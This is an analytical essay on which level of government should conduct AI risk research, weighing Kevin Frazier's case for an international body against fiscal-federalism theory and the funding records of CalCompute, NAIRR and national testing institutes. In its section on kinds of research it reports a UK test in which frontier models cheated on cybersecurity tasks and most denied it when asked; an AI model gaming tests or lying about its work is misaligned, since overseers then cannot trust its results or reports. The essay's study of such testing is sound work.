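# Whether subnational, national or international bodies should conduct AI risk research

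## What AI risk research is and who carries it out

AI risk research is research to detect, measure and explain harms that artificial intelligence systems may cause. It differs from research to improve or sell those systems, and from regulation, which sets rules and penalties. Universities, non-profit groups and companies that build AI all do some of this research. Since 2023 governments have done it too, mostly through specialist institutes that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

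A public research body can belong to a US state, province or city, to a country, or to several countries together. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, the law professor Kevin Frazier (2024) argued that an international body is best suited to AI risk research. He wants public bodies to do this research because companies gain little from looking for AI risks. In the podcast interview *Kevin Frazier on Prioritizing AI Research* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Patja, 2024), he compared AI companies with early carmakers, who saw what crashes did to passengers but did not do thorough research and share it with the authorities.

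### Four kinds of work

The term covers four kinds of work, and a body well equipped for one of them may be badly equipped for another.

Experiments on models are the kind of AI risk research that most often reaches the newspapers. Researchers give a model tasks, or try to provoke it, and record what it does. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, list the usual forms: automated tests of what a model can do, "red-teaming" (experts try to make the model produce something harmful), studies of how much a model adds to a person's abilities, and tests of agents, which are AI systems that act with some autonomy. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating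 cheated*). Such experiments need access to the models, computing power and people who know how to build the tests.

The value of such a result depends on how the testers chose the tasks and scored the answers, so developing test methods is a line of work in itself. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on tests in which software runs a model through a fixed set of tasks and scores it. The guidance covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the draft, consistent practices in the field "are only beginning to emerge". In November 2026, NIST published another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Uplift is the help a system gives a person beyond what that person could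 do without it, and "SI", for super intelligence, is the term NIST now uses instead of AI.

Risk research is hard to separate from benchmarking, though Frazier distinguished the two in the podcast. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it made in partnership with a US government testing centre. DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026), so it is clearly risk research as well.

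Tests before release are incomplete, because people use AI products in ways that no tester tried and companies keep changing the products. Kore and Dhawan cite a warning from three researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that small changes to a product built on a model can change its behaviour unpredictably, so a test of one version may tell little about the next. Incident reports and field studies help fill this gap with evidence of harms in use, but public work on collecting such evidence is still at an early stage. In 2025 the US testing centre held three workshops and reviewed the literature on how to monitor AI systems after release. The resulting report, NIST (2026), categorises the gaps and barriers in monitoring and describes how evidence might be collected, but does not count harms. A further NIST workshop in May 2026 drew more than 400 participants, and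 NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists monitoring, evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as future work.

In a scientific assessment, experts weigh existing research and state what is agreed and what is in dispute, without running new experiments. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors review the published literature and draft reports that outside experts and governments then comment on. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 for a similar purpose. The literature review *International AI Institutions* describes several earlier proposals, including a Commission on Frontier AI from Ho and colleagues and a global scientific body from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman. An assessment needs little computing power, but it does need experts willing to give up their time and governments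 willing to accept what they write.

### Three levels, and the European Union

The best-known subnational example is CalCompute, a public research cloud that California state senator Scott Wiener proposed so that academics and start-ups could do advanced AI work. The cloud could be used for risk research, but also for product development, and Wiener presented it as a way to "foster innovation for small businesses". US states and cities also do the less visible work of collecting records of accidents and complaints in the places where harm happens.

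National institutes do most of the government testing of frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, evaluates models for risks to national security and public safety and studies ways to reduce those risks. It recently found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use estimates like these to judge how long they have to prepare for a new capability.

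The US testing centre, which is part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it became CAISSI, the last two letters standing for super intelligence. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its remit also includes assessing foreign systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and it has evaluated several Chinese models. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research, although the draft on uplift came out later that month.

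Neither institute regulates. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that UK AISI "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The US centre works on voluntary standards.

At the international level, the UN panel assesses research, and national institutes coordinate research and share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Governments launched the Network in Seoul in May 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its membership is international, but the laboratories and staff remain national.

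The European Union is hard to classify as national or international. It has 27 member countries, but it passes binding law, which most international bodies cannot do. Its AI Office carries out the EU's AI Act and contains a unit for AI safety. Kore and Dhawan point out that this ties technical evaluation directly to enforcement. Frazier groups "regional" efforts with domestic ones and contrasts both with a truly international body. He is not quite consistent, since one of his two models for international research is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve European countries founded.

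It seems best to count the EU as an international body with unusual powers and to be careful about drawing conclusions from its record. If the AI Office obtained documents from a company that had refused them to the Network, the likely reason would be that EU law backed the request. The number of countries making the request might not have mattered, and a new international institute without such a law could not expect similar success.

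### Frazier's argument for an international body

Frazier's case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Research into the risks of a new technology should come before regulation and inform it.
2. Good risk research needs large and stable funding, expertise and independence.
3. Subnational and national bodies lack these, at least on the scale that a worldwide problem demands.
4. An international body can supply them.
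5. So an international body is the best place for AI risk research.

The opening premise is based on what Frazier calls the research-regulation cycle. Researchers study the risks of a technology and turn their findings into recommendations that policymakers can use. Regulators act on the recommendations and fund research into open questions, which starts the cycle again.

His example is car safety in the United States. For decades after the Model T, as Frazier tells it, people learned about the dangers of cars mainly from accidents, and lawmakers relied on accident reports that often left out the cause of a crash or whether anyone could have prevented it. Insurers, who were paying the claims, began to record the speed, the type of car and where the passengers ended up, and they pooled these records. Then their research body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, started to crash cars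 under controlled conditions. Today that institute and the federal road safety agency design tests from accident data and publish the protocols and results. Regulators then update the safety standards and the rules on crash reporting, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests.

The history of car safety supports the claim that research improves regulation once the cycle is running. It gives less support to the claim that research comes first, because car safety research came late. Frazier acknowledges this and argues that AI should not have to wait as long as cars did. The history does not support the claim about which level of body should do the research. Local and state governments supplied accident reports, a national agency set standards, and a private institute funded by insurers ran crash tests with a core staff of fewer than ten engineers and scientists. This work did not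 need an international body. Frazier's best reply would be that AI is far more expensive to study than cars. A crash-test laboratory can buy a car from a dealer, but an unreleased frontier model is not for sale, and serious work on it takes more computing power than most public bodies own. If that is right, the argument depends heavily on cost and access, and the car example cannot support it.

Frazier judges risk research by three standards: how many experiments researchers run, how readily policymakers can use the findings, and how fully the work covers the places and periods in which harm may occur. Meeting these standards depends on funding, expertise and independence. Most of the funding has to be public, because investors see no return in identifying dangers. Expertise improves the work and makes policymakers more likely to use it, since they rely on people with a reputation. Independence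 matters because political supporters and funders can steer researchers away from awkward subjects, and a known tie to industry gives regulators and the public a reason to doubt even sound results.

The evidence that subnational and national bodies fall short is weaker than the premise. Frazier argues that no US state could match what the big technology companies spend on chips, that a single country draws on a limited pool of experts, and that governments tend to give their research bodies the additional job of promoting national industry. He then examines CalCompute and the National AI Research Resource, a scheme from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI to give US researchers shared computing power and government data. He considers both proposals insufficient, though not bad ideas. But both are computing facilities open to many kinds of user, whereas UK AISI mainly does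 testing, so the proposals' weaknesses as risk research bodies do not show that a national testing institute would perform poorly.

An international body could pool contributions from its members, recruit from many countries and work without a mandate to help any one country's industry. Frazier added in the podcast that governments that distrust the United States are more likely to accept findings when an international group of experts took part in the work. These advantages are plausible, but they all depend on a condition that Frazier himself states, "the proper governance structure and funding mechanisms". In the podcast he called the paper "idealized". The comparison is therefore between domestic proposals, which have budgets and political compromises, and an international body that does not yet have either.

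Frazier's argument also does not fit the body he ends up favouring. He thinks an AI laboratory modelled on CERN is unlikely to work, because countries will not pool their resources in a field so close to defence and commerce, and he finds a panel modelled on the IPCC more feasible. Yet the shortage of chips and data mainly affects people who run experiments, and such a panel runs none. Frazier does expect an AI panel to cost more than its climate counterpart, since experts are scarce and the research is harder to verify. Even so, his strongest reasons for an international body support a laboratory. Assessment may belong at one level and experiments at another, but his single conclusion does not allow for this.

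The premises can fail separately, and the following sections test each one. They also have to be weighed against three rival answers. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) defend national institutes on their record. They call UK AISI "highly effective" over its first three years and count similar organisations in ten other countries, though they add that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. Wiener's CalCompute would give research capacity to a US state. Kore and Dhawan describe an arrangement between Frazier's and the purely national one, in which each country keeps its own institute and the institutes work together through the Network. They regard this collaboration as part of the institutes' design from the start.

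## How a public task is matched to a level of government

Frazier's claim that US states and single countries will do too little AI risk research raises an older question in economics about which level of government should provide a public service. Economists have studied this question since the 1950s under the name of fiscal federalism, the division of taxing and spending among levels of government. Their theory is mostly about parks, schools and roads. Much of it applies to research, but research differs from those services in ways that change which level should provide it.

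### The decentralisation theorem

The American economist Wallace Oates gave the best-known answer in 1972. It applies to a service that people use within one area, such as snow clearing, when a central government could not supply it more cheaply than local governments and none of its effects cross local boundaries. *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization*, by Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues, quotes his conclusion that welfare "will always be at least as high (and typically higher)" if each area gets the amount that suits it than if every area gets the same amount. The gain comes from differences in local needs. Maine needs more snow ploughs than Arizona, so any uniform number is wrong for at least one of them.

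Hills (2009), in *Federalism and Public Choice*, finds it odd to assume that a central government must treat all places alike, since Congress is free to give Maine a larger grant for snow ploughs than Arizona. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, had already argued that a central agency rarely knows what each place wants, and that political pressure for equal treatment would stop it from acting on that knowledge even if it did. Oates would assign a service to "the lowest level of government that encompasses spatially the benefits and costs". He offered this as a guideline and warned that it is more complicated to apply above the nation state, for example in the European Union.

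Research findings do not meet the condition about boundaries. If a British institute publishes a way to catch models that cheat on tests, officials in Canada or Kenya can use it immediately without limiting Britain's use of it. Economists call such a benefit to outsiders a spillover. Research does not meet the condition about cost either, because developing a test for fifty governments costs about as much as developing it for one.

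For some AI risk research, even needs differ little from place to place. Whether a model can guide a novice through making a toxin hardly depends on the country where the novice lives. But how people use a chatbot, in which language and with what harm, varies from place to place, so the theorem still partly applies to research on those questions.

The theorem does not cover cases where its conditions fail, so such a failure does not imply that central provision is better. The usual way to extend the theorem is to weigh the gain from local tailoring against the loss from spillovers. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes a model by Besley and Coate with two communities whose tastes differ. In that model, local provision is better when spillovers are weak, and central provision is better when they are strong.

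Local governments can sometimes deal with spillovers without a central government. In a model by Wellisch, communities pay each other to prevent unwanted migration, and these payments also solve the spillover problem. This is little help with AI research, since people do not choose where to live based on the quality of nearby testing institutes. Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues offer a more practical exception, which they tested on education and health services in 135 countries over 30 years. Elected local governments did best where national party leaders controlled who could stand for local office, because such leaders have a reason to care about effects on neighbouring districts. That condition is not met in the United States, where parties choose their candidates in primaries, or internationally, since no party picks candidates for office across several countries.

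### The European Union's subsidiarity test

EU law contains a similar rule, called the principle of subsidiarity. Under Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, in areas where the EU does not have exclusive power, it may act only if its member countries cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves, whether nationally or through their regions and cities. The EU must also be able to achieve the objective better because of the scale or effects of the action. "Scale" and "effects" correspond closely to the savings and spillovers in Oates's theorem. But an economist would choose whichever arrangement produced more welfare, even by a little, while the treaty requires the EU to show first that the lower levels fall short.

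Whether there is a case for EU action on AI risk research depends on how the objective is worded. If the objective is a competent institute that tests frontier models, the case fails, because the UK had one within a few years and a large EU country could presumably build one too. If the objective is all the research that is worth its cost to everyone who benefits, single countries will fall short, as a small calculation shows. The treaty also limits the EU to acting "in so far as" the conditions hold, which leaves room for the EU to fund some of the work and national institutes to carry it out.

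### Why separate governments spend too little

Suppose ten equal jurisdictions together spend R million dollars a year on AI risk research. They share all findings, so each benefits from the total spending, regardless of who paid. Each gains 20 ln(R) million dollars. The natural logarithm, ln, represents diminishing returns because R must double each time to add the same amount, about 14 million dollars, to each jurisdiction's gain. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

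A jurisdiction that decides alone weighs the cost of each extra million against the benefit to its own residents. That benefit is the derivative of 20 ln(R), or 20/R. When the total is 10 million, another million brings the jurisdiction roughly 2 million, so it gains by spending more. At R = 20, the extra million brings 1 million, and after that it brings less than it costs. The total therefore stops at 20 million, or 2 million each if the jurisdictions split it evenly.

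If the ten decide jointly, they count the benefit to all of them, which is 10 × 20/R, or 200/R. This equals 1 at R = 200. Each jurisdiction then pays 20 million and gains about 106 million, a net gain of about 86 million. When they acted separately, each paid 2 million and gained about 60 million, a net gain of about 58 million. Separate decisions therefore cost each jurisdiction about 28 million a year, and the ten together about 280 million, even though each chose sensibly given what the others were doing.

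More jurisdictions make the shortfall worse. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian proves that when identical parties decide separately, the total they contribute stays the same however many there are, while the best total keeps rising. Fifty jurisdictions of this kind would still spend only 20 million in total, when the best total would be 1,000 million. On this reasoning, US states are in a worse position than a handful of large countries.

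The result changes a good deal if one country is much larger than the rest. If it gains 110 ln(R) and the nine others gain 10 ln(R) each, the benefits still add up to 200 ln(R), so the best total is still 200 million. Acting alone, the large country spends until 110/R = 1, or 110 million. At that point another million would bring a small country only about 90,000 dollars, so the small countries pay nothing. This is an example of a general result in Varian's paper, that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays for everything and the others free-ride.

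That may be unfair to the large country, but it produces more than half the ideal amount of research without any agreement. Moving to the ideal amount would now be worth only about 30 million a year to the ten countries together. In AI, the large country would presumably be the United States, home to most of the leading developers. Yet ABC News described the US testing centre as tiny, which suggests a weakness in the model's assumption that governments spend whatever amount would benefit them most.

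Suppose the ten jurisdictions are equal again but keep their findings secret. Each now benefits only from its own research and spends 20 million dollars on it, so total spending is 200 million, which equals the joint optimum. But each has only the knowledge that its own 20 million bought, and after paying for it is about 40 million better off, compared with 58 million when they shared findings and free-rode on one another. A large worldwide budget for AI risk research is therefore poor evidence that the world is getting enough of it.

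The figures so far assume that agreement costs nothing. Ten equal jurisdictions could spend up to 280 million a year on reaching and maintaining an agreement and still not lose by it. Where one country dominates, the limit is 30 million. Each party also has a reason to stay outside. If nine of the ten equal jurisdictions agree, they will fund 180 million of research. The tenth will benefit without paying and be about 104 million better off, compared with 86 million if it joined. All ten have the same incentive to stay out, so an agreement that would benefit them all may never be reached.

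A central government can correct the shortfall without doing any research itself by offering matching grants, in which it pays a share of whatever local governments spend. Agrawal and colleagues trace this remedy to Oates. The more the benefits spill over, the larger the share should be. If the central government pays 90 cents of every dollar, a jurisdiction weighs a marginal benefit of 20/R against a cost of only 0.1, and total spending reaches 200 million, provided that each jurisdiction treats its own tax bill as fixed.

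This bears on Frazier's argument, because spillovers are a good reason for a higher level of government to pay for research but a much weaker reason for it to run the laboratory. Congress could already give US states matching grants. But no international body has a general power to tax, so an international fund for national institutes would rely on voluntary contributions, and countries would face the same temptation to free-ride.

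### When one success is enough, and when every place counts

The calculation assumed that research adds up, so that a million dollars spent in Ohio and a million in France give everyone two million dollars' worth of research. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that public goods need not work this way. Varian illustrates three possibilities with a city's defences. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the work put into it, the city's safety depends on total effort. If an enemy will climb over at the lowest point, it depends on the weakest effort. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best single effort.

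The same ten jurisdictions and the same formula give very different results under the three rules:

| What everyone benefits from | Separate decisions | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 20 million in all | 200 million in all, divided in any way |
| The best-funded single programme | One programme of 20 million | One programme of 200 million |
| The worst-funded programme | 20 million each | 20 million each |

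Under the weakest-effort rule the shortfall disappears. A jurisdiction that spends less than the others lowers everyone's result, including its own, so it has a reason to keep up. Raising the minimum by one million would require all ten to spend another million, which would cost more than the benefit is worth. Hirshleifer found that, in general, this rule greatly reduces the shortfall and the best-effort rule makes it worse. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* by having people play such games, and the players' choices strongly confirmed them.

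Two things can still go wrong under the weakest-effort rule. First, since nobody gains by doing more than the least active party, all ten could get stuck at 5 million each. Varian thinks the highest level they could settle at is the most likely, because everybody prefers it, but an agreed minimum standard would make it more certain. Second, the jurisdictions may benefit unequally. If one gains only half as much from the work as the rest, it stops at 10 million, and the others have no reason to go further. The best level for the group is 19 million each, so the other nine would benefit from helping to pay for the tenth's share.

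In AI risk research, only one team needs to find and publish a hidden flaw in a model. A second discovery adds little except confirmation. The same goes for inventing a test method. For this kind of work, it makes sense to concentrate money in the most capable body, whatever its level of government. Routine testing of many models is closer to total effort, since each institute can test some of the models and publish its results.

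Monitoring harms in use requires records from many countries, because good records in one country may not reveal a harm that arises in another that keeps no records of accidents. But the weakest-effort rule applies only partly. A fault that injures users everywhere will show up in the first country with a decent reporting system, and one good monitor is then enough. Wide coverage matters most for harms that depend on a local language, a local school system or an unusual way of using a product. An international body could help here by setting a minimum standard and paying for poorer countries to reach it, though it could not easily collect all the records itself.

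Writing a scientific assessment is a best single effort, because one excellent report can serve every government. But every government's participation counts when it comes to accepting the report. If half of them refuse, the report's quality will not make up for their absence.

### The case for many experimenters

The strongest reason to keep several research bodies is that a discovery may need only one of them to succeed, and nobody knows beforehand which one will. Justice Louis Brandeis made a similar argument about US states in a 1932 Supreme Court dissent. He wrote that one "courageous State" could act as a laboratory for new policies, while other states would be safe if the policies failed. Gewirtzman (2015), in *Complex Experimental Federalism*, finds the idea in an 1888 book by James Bryce and sets out its modern version: fifty states working on a problem at once learn faster than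 one national government, and a failed policy harms only the state that tried it.

Brandeis was writing about laws that governments try out on their residents. Testing an AI model in a laboratory puts very few residents at risk, so the argument about containing failure is much weaker here. The argument for variety still holds, because ten teams with different ideas about where a model might fail are more likely to find the fault than one team with one idea.

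Separate governments may not try different things. Rose-Ackerman argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) that politicians who hope to be re-elected have a reason to wait and copy what has worked elsewhere. A governor whose experiment fails may lose the next election, and neighbouring governments can imitate a successful experiment without taking that risk.

Imitation is common. In *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, Strumpf (2002) describes a 1931 California trade law that ten other US states copied word for word, including two serious typographical errors. Some evidence also suggests that elections make politicians cautious. In *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann studied US governors around the 1996 welfare reform. Governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking re-election, and governors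 with strong support experimented less than those with little. This is consistent with a fear of losing office, but it does not show whether the cautious governors were waiting to copy other states.

In Strumpf's own model, two regions each choose between a policy whose results they know and an experimental one whose results they don't. Each can watch the other's experiment and copy it if it works, so each is tempted to let the other go first, even if no official faces an election. A central government that must choose one policy for both regions experiments more than the two would separately if and only if what works in one region is very likely to work in the other.

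Much AI risk research is in that position. A model that will help write malicious software in Texas will also do so in Denmark, so governments have a strong incentive to wait for someone else to test it. Strumpf also found a case that favours Brandeis. If several different experiments are available, a region can learn more by trying something new than by repeating its neighbour's experiment, and separate governments may then experiment more.

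In *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, Cai and Treisman (2007) reject the assumption that a central government can try only one policy at a time. They cite a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 local pilot schemes within five years in the UK, a highly centralised country. In their model, where politicians compete for votes by promising policies, central government usually produces at least as many local experiments as separate districts do. It also diversifies its experiments, whereas separate districts may all pick the same one because it looks most promising to each.

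For research, Cai and Treisman's assumption is more realistic. A national or international funder can easily pay ten teams to use ten methods, as science funders already do. Variety is therefore a reason to have many teams, but not necessarily to have many governments paying for them. Having separate governments fund research does protect against one funder's misjudgment. If a single funder decides that some risk is not worth studying, all ten teams may go without money to study it.

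Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) describes a proposed tournament that a national government would run among US states to encourage more policy experiments. The state whose policy had the best results would keep it, and the others would have to adopt it. Research could use a gentler version, such as a large prize for the best new test, since nobody needs to be forced to use a free finding.

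### Central or dispersed AI governance

The most direct treatment of the problem for AI is *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), which is about governance, meaning the coordination, oversight and regulation of the technology. It compares the record of international bodies in trade, the environment and other fields, and identifies six considerations in deciding whether to centralise. Political power and efficiency favour a central institution. Slowness and brittleness count against it, as does the difficulty of getting many countries to accept demanding rules. Forum shopping, in which governments or companies pick the venue that suits them, and policy coordination can count for or against it.

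The efficiency argument applies to research almost unchanged. Cihon and colleagues observe that separate organisations must each hire scarce machine learning experts. A regulator needs a few of these experts as advisers, but a research institute needs them to do most of the research.

Political power matters less for a research body, because it does not need much power over governments. The World Trade Organization had so much that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. A research body does need companies to let it examine their models, and where this depends on consent, a company can go forum shopping, choosing the tester it prefers. Cihon and colleagues noticed something similar in 2020, when leading AI firms had joined an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and seemed to give UN meetings a lower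 priority.

Delay is a more serious problem for research than for rules. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in cyber abilities, so if a laboratory needed a treaty and the treaty took as long as Kyoto, it would open many generations after the models that prompted it. Cihon and colleagues suggest that informal groups of like-minded countries may move faster, and a research partnership can start as such a group.

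An international research body can work with few members. International rules face a trade-off between how many countries join and how much the rules require. For example, negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement's legal obligations so that the United States could join. A country that ignores an emissions rule undermines it, but a research body's findings are still true if a country stays out. The members do lose that country's money and experts, and it can use the findings without contributing.

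Brittleness is harder to dismiss, because a central body gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic. They add that many small institutions are also vulnerable, because powerful interests can afford to send people to all of them. But a second research institute has a value that a second regulator may lack. Conflicting findings are a nuisance, but they at least alert people that somebody has made a mistake. Conflicting rules can do damage, as when the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases.

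Cihon and colleagues do not choose between the two arrangements. They mainly warn that a badly designed central institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", since an ineffective body may stand in the way of better ones. They advise governments to watch whether existing bodies work together and fill gaps before deciding to centralise. The later review *International AI Institutions* still treats the question as open, and mentions an intermediate design in which a new body would coordinate the work of many others. In research, the main danger of a poor international laboratory is that it could hire the people national institutes need, even though it could not forbid those institutes to test models.

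## Money, computing power and staff

Spillovers explain why separate governments may choose to spend too little on AI risk research. Frazier makes the stronger claim that a US state or a single country could not afford enough of it even if it wanted to. His main evidence is company spending. Meta planned in 2024 to spend billions of dollars on computing, and he concludes that "no single U.S. state could foot that bill". He also considers national programmes small, citing the 140 million dollars that the US National Science Foundation was to divide among six AI research projects, only some of them about risk.

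### What public bodies have

Public money for AI research goes partly to testing institutes, which employ people to examine models, and partly to shared computing centres, which lend chips to researchers who may or may not study risk. The table includes both. Its figures for Empire AI (a university computing consortium in New York), the British and EU computing programmes and the American pilot are second-hand, taken from the UC CalCompute Coalition's *Where Things Stand* (2026). The coalition campaigns for public computing in California, so it is an interested party.

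| Body | Level | Resources | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute, California | US state | No appropriation | December 2026 |
| Empire AI, New York | US state | 400 million dollars | 2026 |
| US testing centre | National | Up to 10 million dollars from Congress for the year | 2024 |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | National | About 5,000 H100 chips | 2026 |
| UK AISI | National | £120 million; more than 100 technical staff | October 2026; 2025 |
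| UK AI Research Resource | National | £300 million | 2026 |
| EU AI Office | EU | More than 125 staff, for all its duties | 2025 |
| EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme | EU | €7 billion for 2021–2027 | 2026 |
| The Network | International | No laboratories or research staff of its own | 2026 |

The international level is the poorest. If Frazier argues that a well-designed international body might raise more, he should also judge US states and countries by what they might raise.

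Company spending is a poor yardstick for any of these bodies, because if risk research had to keep pace with the industry's infrastructure, nobody in the public sector could do it. Amazon plans about 220 billion dollars of capital spending for 2026, Fortune reported in October, or roughly 600 million a day. Empire AI's entire 400 million dollars equals about 16 hours of that spending, and UK AISI's £120 million equals about six. If all 193 members of the United Nations each paid 100 million dollars a year into an international body, the total of 19.3 billion would still be less than a tenth of Amazon's planned spending.

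A testing institute does not need as much computing infrastructure as AI companies do, because companies buy most of theirs to train new models and serve customers, which the institute does not do.

### CalCompute

California's attempt to build a public computing cluster, CalCompute, shows what can go wrong at the level of a US state. The cluster first appeared in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. A year later he signed a narrower law that kept it, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The law gives the cluster two purposes, "fostering research and innovation that benefits the public" and widening access to computing so that more people can innovate. The state must fully own and host the platform, provide staff to run it and help its users, and place it within the University of California if possible.

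SB 53 only sets up a consortium to design the CalCompute cluster. Its 14 unpaid members are technical experts and representatives of universities, labour organisations and public interest groups. Their report, due by 1 January 2027, must survey California's existing computing platforms, estimate the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, suggest sources of funding, and propose how to decide who may use it. Under the section's final clause, none of this takes effect until the legislature appropriates money for it.

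The money for CalCompute has not come. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the initiative dropped out of the state budget during a review in May. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May lists five items for the Government Operations Agency, which was supposed to host the consortium, but CalCompute is not among them. It is also absent from the enacted budget's chapter on the agency, the California State Budget's *General Government and Statewide Issues*. That chapter includes $1 million to extend Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, to more departments, and $400,000 a year to help businesses in AI, quantum computing and other new sectors.

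An outside group then took over the design work. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the group had the contacts to form a consortium itself and that the agency "gave us their blessing". The consortium now includes researchers from seven California universities and people from Empire AI. Volunteers at CalCompute, the non-profit that has taken the project's name, have been asking donors online for 13,700 dollars to finish the report on the design of the state's public computing cluster. Of this, 3,700 dollars would pay for AI writing and research tools and 10,000 for rented computing. The report may well arrive on time, but the appointed members that the law describes will not have written it.

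In November 2026 the agency recommended that California build CalCompute and let independent researchers use it to test advanced AI systems and safety measures. According to StateScoop, the agency proposed to fund this with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations. The project would then not depend on yearly budget negotiations. The surcharge might raise only a modest amount, though. At 10 per cent, developers would have to pay four billion dollars in fees for the state to collect as much as Empire AI has.

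California does not seem too poor to fund AI risk research. The governor has signed a bill for a state science and health research agency, and LAist's *$7.5B plan for California science agency free from Trump's influence* (2026) reports that the plan will go to voters. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a request from the state's community colleges for $21 million to develop their own AI network. New York found $400 million for Empire AI. These sums are large enough to fund a serious testing programme.

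State funding is unreliable. California expects budget deficits in later years, and in March 2026 its Legislative Analyst's Office advised the legislature to save four million dollars by rejecting a programme of grants for college teaching. A research institute that had to compete for money in the state budget every year could offer its staff little job security. Frazier asks for funding that is both large and stable, and in California stability looks harder to achieve.

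### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the national counterpart of CalCompute, and Congress created a task force to plan it. Frazier describes the proposed budget as 2.6 billion dollars at the start, followed by a little less than a billion every year. The task force requested much less in its report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), where 2.6 billion is the total for the first six years. This covers 750 million every two years for computing and other resources, 55 to 65 million a year to operate the system, and 5 million a year for outside evaluation.

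The average is about $430 million a year. This makes the proposal easier for Congress to afford than Frazier suggests, but supports his complaint that the resource would be small for a country the size of the United States. He estimates about 19,000 users, working on some 2,300 projects. If all the projects ran at the same time, each would have about $190,000 a year. That is far too little to train a frontier model but, as the next part shows, enough to test several.

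A pilot version opened in January 2024. *Where Things Stand* gives its capacity as 3.77 exaflops, or 3.77 billion billion operations a second, and calls this insufficient for national research needs.

Frazier doubts that Congress would keep paying for the full version, and he cites the Superconducting Super Collider as a precedent. American physicists wanted this giant particle accelerator in the 1980s, at a cost of about five billion dollars. In 1992 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding it, while CERN in Europe was working on a similar machine for nearly an eighth of the price. The United States could afford the collider but lacked the political will to keep funding it, and an international body needs political will from many legislatures at once. CERN's pooled funding survived, so this is possible, though particle physics has much less commercial and military value than AI.

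Frazier also criticizes CalCompute and NAIRR for putting innovation first. Wiener was still calling CalCompute a "pro-innovation, pro-little-guy" measure in May 2024, and the NAIRR task force wrote of maintaining "American dominance" in AI. Frazier expects researchers who must keep justifying their budget on those terms to drift away from studying risks.

SB 53 partly supports his view, since both of CalCompute's statutory purposes include the word "innovation" and neither mentions risk. But a California Assembly committee analysis of the bill described the cluster as a way to support "AI research and safety testing", and the agency's recommendations of November 2026 also lean toward that use. Romo, who is leading the design work, told StateScoop that safety oversight is "such a small aspect of what we're talking about". He mainly wants to give communities some control over the technology.

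A shared computing centre can contribute a good deal to risk research even if that is not its main purpose. Its contribution depends on how much machine time goes to such projects. A legislature could reserve a share for them, but neither SB 53 nor the NAIRR plan, as Frazier describes it, reserves such a share.

### Testing a model and training one

The main objection to the cost argument is that studying a model takes far less computing power than making it. Frazier writes that good AI research needs computing resources similar to those of the most advanced laboratories. This is true of research that tries to build better models, but it overstates what most evaluations need by a factor of thousands.

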